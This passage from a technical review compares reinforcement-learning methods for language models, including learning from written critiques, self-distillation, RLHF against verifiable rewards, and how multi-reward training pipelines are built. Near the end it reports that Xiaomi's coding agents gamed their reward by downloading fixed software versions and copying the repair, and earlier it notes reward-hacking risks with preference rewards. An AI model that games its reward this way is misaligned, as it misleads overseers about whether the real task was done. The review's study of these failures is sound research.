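Here $p_{\mathrm{env}}$ is the probability that the reviewer writes $c$ about that response. Suppose the reviewer writes "correct and clear" about 90% of the responses that end in 8 and about 5% of the others. The reference model reaches 8 in 37.5% of its responses. Conditioned on that praise, it should reach 8 in 0.3375/(0.3375 + 0.03125), or 92%, of them.

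Luo and colleagues show that this target is also the best policy for the reward $\log p_{\mathrm{env}}(c\mid q,o)$, where $c$ is the praise, under a KL penalty of strength 1. So the method still has a reward, implicit in how the reviewer tends to respond, but nobody has to calculate it. A developer only needs examples of what the reviewer wrote.

In a second, online stage, the model writes new responses to prompts that include praise, such as "correct and clear". The reviewer comments on each response, and training pairs the response with that comment in place of the praise. If the reviewer writes "1 is not a prime", for example, the model learns to associate the response with that criticism.

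The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. GPT-5-nano also gave each response a score, which served as the reward for GRPO. These are average accuracies:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitating correct responses, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
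| Feedback-conditional policy, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The full method roughly ties with the better GRPO run in each column. But GRPO was trained on a small model's scores, so this doesn't show that comments can match an exact answer check. Luo and colleagues also say the method needs no verifier and no data filtering, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. For the first stage, they kept only prompts with both correct and incorrect responses and took one of each, which required some way to determine which responses were correct.

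The model learned to use the comments. After the first stage, it scored 68.5% on MATH500 when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained a comment calling the response incoherent. Praise for being concise led to shorter responses, which earned more such praise, and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length. Vague comments in the style of an ordinary user led to a score only 2.5 points lower than professional-sounding reviews did, although GPT-5-nano wrote both.

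### Training on the improvement after a critique

Song and colleagues train the policy on its second answer. The policy answers a prompt, a judge writes a critique, and the policy answers again with the critique in its context. The update then makes the second answer more likely given the original prompt alone.

Suppose the critique works so well that all eight second attempts at the primes question reach the correct answer, 8. GRPO's usual baseline would give each an advantage of zero, even though only three of the eight first attempts were right. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts. Each second attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and this falls to zero only when the first attempts are all right too.

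The policy wrote the second answers from a prompt that included the critique, so an exact gradient would weight each answer by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. This ratio varies enormously over long responses. Leaving it out biases the update, but training was more stable and the results were better without it.

Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the judge's critique of its answer, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy can then learn from a paragraph of critique even when its answer fails. The trained model can also critique its own answers at inference, which raised its scores further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

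Llama-3.1-8B was the learner and Qwen3-235B the judge. The scores below are for first attempts without feedback:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Learning from second attempts | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
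| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, plain GRPO applied to both attempts achieved nearly all of the improvement.

The content of the critique mattered: learning from second attempts worked much less well when Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence indicating only whether the answer was correct. But the judge had about 29 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the gain may have come from knowledge in the critiques that the learner lacked.

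### Feedback only when everything fails

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, save the critiques for groups in which every rollout is wrong, where GRPO learns nothing. GPT-4o reads the failed rollouts and writes one comment for the whole group, naming the main problem and the steps to fix it. The policy then samples eight new rollouts with the comment in a reserved place at the start of its reasoning. What happens next depends on the answer check:

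- If some of the new rollouts are correct, GRPO trains on the new group.
- If all are correct, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so a preference loss makes the new rollouts more likely and the earlier failures less likely.
- If all are wrong, GPT-4o comments once more. After a second failure, the method moves on without an update.

The comment itself is never a reward. It changes what the policy samples, and the stored answer decides whether that helped.

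After training on 4,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning tests, compared with 61.2% for GRPO and 62.8% for Song and colleagues' feedback modelling. Using a stronger model to write the comments accounts for only part of this gain, since the average was still 65.6% when the untrained Qwen3-4B wrote them. With comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the average fell to 61.3%, about the same as GRPO. Training also took more computation because of the extra sampling and checking.

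It isn't obvious why this improves answers written without feedback. The GRPO updates on regenerated rollouts keep the comment in the prompt, and keeping it there barely improved first attempts on two of Song and colleagues' puzzles. The preference loss acts more directly, because it can lower the probability of failed answers that the policy wrote before any comment. Removing this loss lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 24.0% to 19.7%, and removing regeneration altogether lowered the score to 16.0%, so the preference loss explains about half of the gain on that test.

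### Comparing the policy with and without the feedback

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from Hübotter and colleagues, doesn't need a second attempt. It works in four steps:

1. The policy writes a rollout.
2. An environment returns feedback, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. The same model, with the feedback added to its prompt, calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of that rollout. In this role it is called the self-teacher.
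4. Training moves the policy's probabilities, without feedback, towards the self-teacher's.

For any token $v$ that could come next at position $t$, with feedback $f$, the advantage is

$$\hat A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid q,f,o_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid q,o_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the policy is about to start its list of primes and gives 1 and 2 a probability of 0.5 each. Adding the comment "1 is not a prime" to the prompt changes these to 0.05 and 0.95. The 1 gets an advantage of $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.30$ and the 2 gets +0.64. Later in the list, the comment hardly changes the probabilities of 11, 13 and 17, so their advantages are near zero. GRPO would have given every token in that rollout the same advantage, −0.77.

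Step 3 generates no new text, so it adds little time. If another rollout in the group succeeded, SDPO can also show that rollout to the self-teacher, so SDPO can run where the environment reports only right or wrong. On the primes question, SDPO could show the self-teacher one of the three rollouts that end in 8.

The self-teacher changes as the policy does, which can make training unstable. Qwen3-8B reached about 50% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, when the self-teacher was updated slowly, but only 36.1% when its changes were unrestrained.

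In the main comparison on these problems, SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the rollouts. After 60 steps, the policy scored 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with successful rollouts alone and 48.3% with both. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's responses were less than a third as long. SDPO depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt, so it helped larger models more and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

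SDPO can also work on a single hard problem, so it can be compared directly with Reflexion-style retries. Hübotter and colleagues did this on nine problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent sampling and 35.6% for retries that kept the feedback in the prompt. The prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts, which may be why SDPO, which changes the weights instead, worked better.

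### Do the gains carry over to new problems?

The 48.8% is a score on the problems that SDPO trained on. Training used half of the tests for each of the 131 problems, and the evaluation used all the tests for the same problems. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, divided the problems into two equal halves, trained on one and tested on the other. These are the changes in percentage points after 200 steps, averaged over four runs:

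| Model | GRPO, new problems | SDPO, new problems | SDPO, training problems with new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 | +17.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 | +16.7 |

SDPO's programs mostly passed tests they had never been run against, so the policy was learning solutions to particular problems, not just how to pass particular tests. The researchers also reproduced SDPO's original lead over GRPO on the training problems after 80 steps, but with the Qwen3 models, GRPO overtook SDPO even on those problems at about 160 steps.

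Half of 131 problems is about 65, so a fall of 2.5 points is fewer than two problems. The small Qwen3 losses could therefore be noise, but the Olmo result is harder to explain that way, and the contrast with GRPO appears on all three models. Training on only 65 problems may exaggerate the failure, and SDPO might do better with thousands of programming problems.

Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on one subject and tested it on others. Accuracy on the training subject averaged 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. But training on any of four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. Training on biology with SDPO, for example, lowered accuracy on materials science from 59.0% to 32.6%. The exception was training on tool use, after which average accuracy on the other subjects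 rose 0.9 points with SDPO and fell 2.1 with GRPO.

This conflicts with Hübotter and colleagues' check for forgetting. After training on code, their SDPO model averaged 42.4% on general tests of knowledge and instruction following, compared with 41.8% for GRPO and 43.5% before training. Both results can be right because the training subjects and tests differ, but the broad tests evidently don't rule out large losses in specific subjects.

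Adhinarta and colleagues also measured how closely the direction of each method's updates matched the policy gradient on new problems. If the self-teacher were the best policy under the KL-penalised objective, moving towards it would be the same as following the policy gradient. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. For Qwen3-8B on code, GRPO scored +0.12 and SDPO −0.17. SDPO's updates hardly varied between runs, so self-distillation does supply a steady signal, but for this model the signal pointed against the policy gradient.

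### A teacher that already has the solution

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A model working on a hard problem often writes "wait" or "maybe" before it goes back and tries something else. When the prompt contains the solution, it doesn't need to. On 100 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 such words per response. With a full solution in its prompt, it averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. Shorter responses explain only part of that drop, because the words were also about a third as frequent per token.

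This affects the policy through the SDPO formula. If "wait" has probability 0.2 without the solution and 0.02 with it, its advantage is −2.30, the same penalty as for wrongly listing 1. Self-distillation therefore makes the policy less likely to check its work, even in rollouts where checking would have found the mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this matters by training the model on one of two sets of 800 responses, all of them correct. Training on responses the model wrote unaided lowered its AIME 2024 score only from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on responses it wrote with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. Wrong answers therefore can't explain the difference. In another experiment, they ran GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express hesitation. Responses became shorter and less accurate, as with SDPO, though accuracy fell less. This is good evidence that suppressing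 doubt causes part of the decline.

When they ran SDPO itself on about 14,000 mathematics questions, the same model's AIME 2024 score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. So a large and varied training set doesn't prevent the problem. With 128 questions or fewer, SDPO quickly learned to answer the training questions well, in responses up to eight times shorter, but the smaller the set, the more its scores on other tests fell. The researchers suggest that this is why SDPO looked so good in chemistry, where the 2,400 questions are variations on six types. A model doesn't need to express doubt in its reasoning if it will be given only familiar questions.

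A related method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), gives the self-teacher a worked solution to every problem. In the original version, the teacher also reasons at length, in what Qwen3 calls thinking mode, while the policy it trains answers more directly. Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two differences by changing the solution in the teacher's prompt. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on three mathematics competitions when it answered without thinking mode:

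| In the teacher's prompt | Teacher in thinking mode | Teacher not in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| The correct solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| A solution to a different problem | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |

The model scored 19.3% before training. Training worked as well with a solution to the wrong problem as with the correct solution, and it worked better with no solution at all. The gain came from the teacher's thinking mode, which led the model to reason at length even when that mode was off. Ordinary supervised training on worked solutions scored higher still, at 50.0%.

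### Which feedback to show

These failures mostly involve complete solutions, and "1 is not a prime" gives away much less. Robert and Qader (2026) conclude in their August review, *One Symptom, Three Levers*, that in mathematics the kind of information matters more than the amount. They borrow a test from robotics, under which help is safe if the learner could work it out from the information it will have later, and risky if the learner can only memorise it.

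Kara and Ersoy had a critic copy the correct steps of the policy's reasoning and rewrite only the wrong ones. A self-teacher given this critique produced a model that scored 5.3 points higher than one trained by a self-teacher given the reference solution, and 16.1 points higher than one trained with GRPO. The reference solution shifts the probabilities of nearly every token, even in steps that were already right, because it words them differently. The critique keeps the wording of those steps, so it shifts probabilities mainly where the reasoning went wrong.

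In the other experiment, by Yu and colleagues, a larger model taught a smaller one. The smaller model scored 63.0% on a general knowledge test when the teacher had no extra information. Giving the teacher the final answer lowered the score to 59.5%, while giving it hints about each step raised the score to 71.3%. Since a separate model did the teaching, this result may not carry over fully to self-distillation.

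In Hübotter and colleagues' comparison, successful rollouts helped slightly more than error messages, which seems to point the other way. But they measured this on the problems the policy was training on, where memorizing a solution counts as success.

Even correct rollouts can narrow the range of methods a model uses. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which the self-teacher saw a randomly chosen successful rollout. The share of problems solved on the first try rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share solved at least once in 16 tries (pass@16) fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. If most correct rollouts list the primes one by one and a few cross out multiples instead, the self-teacher will usually see a list, and the model will gradually stop using the other method.

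The type of model matters too. Kaur and colleagues found that the same information helped models trained to follow instructions but reduced scores by up to 17% for models trained to reason at length.

### Proposed repairs

Kim and colleagues reduced the drop in AIME 2024 scores by removing the long reasoning from the solution shown to the self-teacher and keeping only the final write-up, but the models still finished below their starting scores. Freezing the self-teacher also helped. A teacher that learns from an increasingly confident policy becomes more confident itself, and the effect builds up. On LiveCodeBench, Hübotter and colleagues had found that a slowly changing self-teacher worked slightly better than a frozen one, so the best choice seems to depend on the task.

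Another fix is to train on fewer tokens. Robert and Qader cite an estimate that only about half of the tokens receive an update that pushes towards success, and that using only those would make the signal ten to fifteen times better. Identifying them requires knowing how the rollout turns out, and no training method has yet achieved this gain. A rule that takes less compute uses the teacher's uncertainty. Where several continuations are plausible under the teacher, the policy learns to keep all of them instead of settling on one.

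Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, argue that the loss itself is at fault. They prove that a small step towards a better teacher can make the policy worse. Suppose a question has three possible responses, worth 1, 0.5 and 0:

| | Worth 1 | Worth 0.5 | Worth 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.400 |
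| Teacher | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.475 |

The teacher is better on average but rarely gives the middling response. SDPO's loss, the KL divergence from policy to teacher, most heavily penalises the 0.60 probability that the policy gives this response. An idealised small step lowers that probability and moves about two thirds of what it removes to the worthless response. The average reward therefore falls at first, although fully matching the teacher's probabilities would raise it.

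Their method, DistIL, uses the cross-entropy from teacher to policy:

$$-\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\pi_\theta(v).$$

In the example, a small step then moves all three probabilities straight towards the teacher's, and the reward rises. DistIL also traces later disagreements back to earlier choices. If a rollout contains a plan to test only odd numbers, the disagreement may not appear until the rollout leaves out 2. SDPO would correct the policy at that point, while DistIL would also make the original plan less likely. Agrawal and colleagues report that DistIL outperforms SDPO, OPSD and GRPO in science, code and mathematics.

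Changing the direction of the loss alone is probably not enough. With a fixed teacher, this cross-entropy has the same token-level gradient as the KL divergence from teacher to policy. Adhinarta and colleagues had already used that divergence for OPSD, with a cap on large terms. The gradients of all 24 of their OPSD variants on Qwen3 models still pointed away from the policy gradient on new mathematics problems. If DistIL's gains hold on new problems, they may come from how it credits earlier choices. No loss can help much if the teacher isn't better than the policy.

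### Who supplies the words?

Written feedback changes the form of supervision, but something still has to supply it. On the four points of comparison, the methods look like this:

| Method | Human annotation | Environment | Domain | Form of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-conditional policy | No human comments; correctness labels to select the first examples | A reviewer | Anything a reviewer can assess; tested on reasoning | Written comments |
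| RL from text feedback | Stored answers for mathematics; none for stories | A judge for critiques, and a checker or judge for scores | Puzzles, mathematics, stories | Written critique plus a score |
| MulFeRL | A stored answer for every question | An answer checker and a commenting model | Questions with checkable answers | Binary; comments only guide sampling |
| SDPO | Tests or an answer for every problem | A code sandbox or answer checker | Code, science questions, tool use | A value for every token |
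| OPSD | A worked solution for every problem | None | Mathematics | A value for every token |

OPSD has the most demanding data requirements, because it needs worked solutions, which take more effort to produce than the short answers ordinary RLVR uses. SDPO needs the least extra writing when it trains on code, because the interpreter produces the error messages, but someone still has to provide the tests. The other three methods used comments written by language models. None of these experiments collected comments from people, so the common argument that users already give plenty of free feedback remains largely untested. Luo and colleagues' simulated user comments come closest to testing it.

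A language model can also write a wrong comment. If a judge writes "19 is not a prime" about a correct rollout, SDPO's self-teacher, with that comment in its prompt, would probably give 19 a lower probability, and the policy would learn to omit it. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO may not learn from misleading feedback. MulFeRL is better protected because it checks the final answer. If a group had failed and the judge gave the same comment, most of the new rollouts would end in 7, and the check would reject them. This requires someone to have supplied the stored correct answer, 8.

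## What happens when the rewards are compared directly or combined?

MulFeRL combines written comments with an answer check, and most developers of large models now also combine several rewards. Measuring what each reward contributes requires experiments that change only the reward, and few exist.

### Why most comparisons mislead

According to Pan and colleagues, the optimiser, the choice and labelling of data, the quality of the value estimates, and the sampling settings tend to change along with the reward. Any of these can change a score as much as the reward does. DAPO added 20 points on AIME 2024 with the same answer check, and SDPO led GRPO but fell behind it on new test problems.

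RLHF and RLVR are especially hard to compare because their prompts differ as well as their rewards. An RLVR run normally uses mathematics problems and a checker, while an RLHF run uses conversations and a reward model. If the RLVR model is better at mathematics, the cause could be the problems or the checker.

Differences in compute also make the rewards harder to compare. General-Reasoner's 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 230,000 questions for roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, while another model from the same base trained on 5,000 mathematics problems for about 21 GPU-hours. General-Reasoner's model scores lower on MATH500 (77.0% against 79.8%) but higher on AIME (16.1% against 14.3%). Neither gap is strong evidence about the two rewards, because the amount of training differed so much.

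### One recipe, three sets of prompts

The model with 5,000 problems comes from *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), the most careful comparison of RLHF and RLVR so far. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base many times with the same PPO recipe and no KL penalty. Each run took 5,000 prompts from one of three sources (competition mathematics, General-Reasoner's web questions, or everyday chat requests) and made 15 passes through them, in 60 rounds of 1,024 rollouts.

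A rule checked the mathematics answers, and General-Reasoner's small verifier checked the web answers. The alternative reward was the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores a whole response without seeing a reference answer. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure open-ended quality by having an AI judge compare each response with one from a GPT-4 model. The results are in per cent:

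| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics scores barely depend on the choice of prompts or reward. On MATH500, training on chat prompts with a reward model came within 0.6 points of training on mathematics prompts with a rule, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Scores on HumanEval, a test of short Python functions, were also similar, rising from 58.5% to 82.3% with chat training and 82.9% with mathematics training.

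Open-ended quality depends on both the reward and the training prompts. Replacing the rule with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval when the prompts were mathematics, but 12.7 points when they were web questions. A model can't learn much about conversation from a reward model if every prompt calls for a number. The remaining combination, chat prompts with a verifier, couldn't be tested because chat prompts have no reference answers.

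Chat training scored 2.6 points lower than mathematics training on AIME, and Yin and colleagues conclude that training on mathematics still helps a little with the hardest problems. The evidence is weak for two reasons. Repeating one of their mixed runs with another random seed changed its AIME score by 1.5 points, and the order reversed on the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, where chat training scored 15.7% and mathematics training 13.5%.

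### Why are the mathematics scores so similar?

One explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to good mathematics. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model had the best mathematics score in the JudgeBench comparison, and annotators had used tools to check some of its training data. So although chat training with this model never gives the policy a reference answer, the reward still reflects earlier judgements about correctness.

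Yin and colleagues tried two smaller reward models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. MATH500 scores were 78.6% and 80.0%, and Arena-Hard scores were slightly higher than with the larger model. AlpacaEval scores fell from 61.2% to about 54%, still far above those of any verifier run. A small reward model is evidently enough, but all three reward models learned from the same preference data, so the test doesn't show what would happen with one that had learned only about tone and style.

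The other explanation is that nearly any training would have brought out skills the base model already had. Yin and colleagues argue against the simplest version of this, in which training only fixes formatting. In their analysis of MATH500, wrong answers with sound reasoning but bad formatting made up only 1.8% of the base model's responses, while reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20% in the trained models. However, they counted endlessly repeated text and restated problems as reasoning errors, so some of that drop could come from less repetition rather than better reasoning.

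Several details support this. One pass through the chat prompts, only four rounds of training, had already raised the MATH500 score to 77.2%. The base model hit the length limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard prompts, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with a rule-based reward. This may be why training on mathematics alone improved its conversation so much. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter base model scored 32.9% on HumanEval, well below the smaller model's 58.5%. It is unlikely to be worse at programming, since repairing the line breaks in 239 of its MBPP answers raised its score on that benchmark from 9.8% to 43.1%.

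Yin and colleagues didn't include a run with random rewards, which would have helped to separate these explanations because random rewards alone produced large gains in an earlier Qwen mathematics model. They did train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but its MATH500 score started at 43.6% and finished between 42.6% and 47.8% with every reward. Since no reward improved the score much, the similar results provide little evidence about which reward is better.

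The 220 or so mathematics prompts in the chat set may also have been enough, since Wang and colleagues got most of the gain on a different Qwen model by training on a single problem.

### How far does the chat result carry?

A language model, Qwen2-72B, scored the open-ended answers, with no human raters. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, chat training still won, but its lead over mathematics training shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. The ranking therefore seems solid, but the size of the advantage seems to depend on the judge. Length explains little of the advantage, because AlpacaEval's score already adjusts for length and the Arena-Hard lead remained after a correction for length and formatting. Judges and reward models could still share other preferences that people don't have.

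The runs were also short, with about 61,000 rollouts each compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million, and responses were limited to 3,072 tokens. The policy therefore had little time to find flaws in the reward model, even without a KL penalty. Chat training's MBPP score fell from 61.1% after ten passes to 56.4% after fifteen, while mathematics training with a rule stayed at about 61%. The drop may be an early sign that the policy was exploiting such flaws. But the web run with a verifier also lost 2.5 points over the same period, so the reward model may not be the cause.

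Pan and colleagues' view that RLHF is ill-suited to reasoning now looks too strong when solutions are short and the reward model is good. Yin and colleagues' experiment provides no evidence for or against that view when reasoning runs to tens of thousands of tokens.

More chat data improved chat scores more than math scores. With 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 prompts, AlpacaEval scores were 34.8%, 46.4% and 61.2%, while MATH500 scores were 76.4%, 78.6% and 79.2%. The larger sets also got more rounds of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra prompts or the extra training helped.

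### Intrinsic against verifiable rewards

He and colleagues complain that researchers have tested intrinsic rewards on different models and in different settings, without systematic comparison. In their matched run, majority voting at first performed about as well as true answers, then collapsed. *SARL* also made a matched comparison and found nearly equal scores for four very different rewards.

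*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that intrinsic rewards usually can't surpass rewards based on correctness unless the model already covers good answers well enough, and that they tend to lead to reward hacking or a loss of variety. The main contrary result is from Zhao and colleagues' run, in which self-certainty beat true answers, but only on code, so the result concerns transfer from mathematics.

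*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) is better suited to the question. It trains one small reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, either with GRPO and test cases or with one of four certainty rewards. However, training lasts only 100 steps, which is likely to make intrinsic rewards look better than they would in a longer run, since He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run took about 1,000 updates to collapse.

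### Mixing two rewards in one run

Yin and colleagues also trained on an even mix of mathematics and chat. Using the reward model for everything gave 78.6% on MATH500 and 54.0% on AlpacaEval. Using the rule for the mathematics half instead gave 81.0% on MATH500 and 46.5% on AlpacaEval. The gain on MATH500 may be noise, because a repeat of the run that used only the reward model scored 80.6%. The drop on AlpacaEval is larger than the difference between the repeats.

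The scale of the rewards may explain why a rule on the mathematics prompts makes a model worse at chat. In PPO, a reward that varies more produces larger updates. If two chat replies score 12 and 4, they differ by 8, while a right and a wrong mathematics answer differ by only 1, so the chat prompts would dominate training. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20, which reduces that difference of 8 to 0.4. They give no results for other divisors, so their mixture may have favoured mathematics more than it needed to.

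GRPO avoids this problem by dividing by the standard deviation within each group, but this can give tiny score differences as much influence as correctness. If four replies to a chat prompt score 7.90 and four score 7.91, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four were wrong and four were right. The reward model can't reliably detect a difference that small.

Scale matters again when one response receives two rewards. Each rollout on the primes question could get 1 point for a correct answer plus a clarity score out of 10. A correct rollout with a clarity score of 5 would then get 6, while a rollout with the wrong answer, 9, and a clarity score of 8 would get 8. Dividing the clarity scores by 10 reverses the order, to 1.5 against 0.8, so the choice of divisor determines how many clarity points can make up for a wrong answer.

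### Does the order matter?

Yin and colleagues also applied the rewards one after the other. Each stage lasted as long as a full run in the earlier experiments:

| Order of training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a rule, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then mathematics with a rule | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Web with a verifier, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
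| Chat, then web with a verifier | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Starting with mathematics gave the highest MATH500 score of any 4-billion-parameter run, but that run had twice as much training as the mixed runs. A final stage of mathematics lowered the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score by 9.0 points, while a final stage of varied web questions lowered it by only 0.8. Arena-Hard scores hardly changed in either case. Each row is a single run, so the safest conclusion is that a narrow final stage can undo some of the gains from an earlier one.

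*GLM-5* (2026) reports the same kind of loss in a much larger pipeline, where training for one objective after another gradually weakened earlier skills. Its developers added a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to one large mixture

*DeepSeek-R1* describes an early large-scale combination of rule-based rewards and reward models. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, rules scored answers in mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses to general requests. The developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

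NVIDIA's Nemotron reports show how unsettled the order still is. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) states that training on all tasks at once is more stable and less prone to reward hacking than separate stages. The comparison is with NVIDIA's previous models, which differed in other ways too. Since then, the company has used at least three arrangements:

- *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from April, puts verifiable rewards first, then software engineering, then RLHF. Software tasks get their own stage because their rollouts are so slow that they would hold up everything else.
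- *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, applies verifiable and preference rewards together, sending each sample to the right verifier or reward model.
- *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), also from October, starts with RLHF and then trains on tool use and software.

Some developers use only one kind of reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline with verifiable rewards alone. Every prompt has an exact check, and the developers didn't want noise from a reward model to dominate the updates. *Olmo 3* (2025) instead describes tuning on preferences first, then applying reinforcement learning to both checkable and uncheckable prompts.

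### A single run with many graders

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one of the largest openly documented mixtures. After a short supervised stage, a single run covers four domains, with a different reward for each type of task:

| Task | What supplies the reward |
|---|---|
| Programming | Hidden tests, plus a comparison of the solutions that pass |
| Office work | Yes-or-no rubric items, some checked by code and some by a language model |
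| Open-ended visual design | A rubric for basic quality, then a comparison of all designs in the group |
| Copying a given design | Similarity to the original image, plus a language-model judge |
| Reproducing a security flaw | A match with the known type and location of the crash |

The programming tasks come from code repositories, requests from Xiaomi's employees, written specifications and outside datasets. The security tasks come from a public collection of confirmed bugs. Agents build the office environments, write the tasks and draft the rubrics. A reviewing agent then revises criteria that are too strict or too lenient. An earlier version of MiMo, frozen after supervised training, grades the office work during the run.

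If all 16 programs in a group pass the tests, an elegant solution gets the same binary reward as a clumsy one. A grader that reads the programs together can tell the two apart, and it can also cancel the reward of a solution that cheated. Grading accounted for 12.7% of the larger model's $2.6 million training cost.

Each training step uses 1,568 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Tasks differ widely in how long they take and how often the model succeeds, so the tasks that finish first could crowd out the others. MiMo's developers added a component that keeps the proportions of tasks stable. Over the run, the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4% to 72.6%, and the smaller model's rose from 48.7% to 65.7%. These gains show that the mixture works as a whole, but they don't separate the effect of the graders from that of the tasks or the computing power.

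Adding graders also creates more opportunities for reward hacking. Xiaomi's coding agents downloaded newer versions of the software they were supposed to fix and copied the repair. The developers removed leaked solutions, blocked network access, and had another agent search for exploits until it found none. They still audit rollouts during training because the policy may find an exploit that the searching agent missed.

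### Separate specialists, merged by distillation

Many 2026 pipelines instead train a separate specialist with each kind of reward, then combine the specialists in one model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) entirely replaces the mixed stage of DeepSeek's previous pipeline. Its developers trained more than ten specialists with GRPO, then had a single student learn from all of them. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar process with twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) uses seven.

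The method is on-policy distillation. The student writes a rollout, and the specialist for that domain assigns a probability to each token. Each token's advantage follows SDPO's formula, with the specialist in place of the self-teacher. If the student gives the mistaken 1 a probability of 0.5 and the mathematics specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is again −2.30.

Distillation removes the problem of rewards being on different scales. One specialist may have trained on 0s and 1s and another on scores up to 30, but the student learns only from log-probabilities, which are in the same units for every specialist. Motif 3's developers turn the verifier off during this stage, so the original rewards affect the student only through the specialists.

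*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the most detail. After 120 steps of joint training, the larger model, Super, branches into specialists:

- The agent specialist trains on terminal, software and search tasks that run in full, with up to two hours per rollout.
- The reasoning specialist trains on 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. Tests score the programs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash compares the other answers with references.
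- The alignment specialist trains mainly on preferences, including newly collected ones. A reward model that writes out its reasoning compares each response with a fixed one from another company's model and averages the scores on several criteria.
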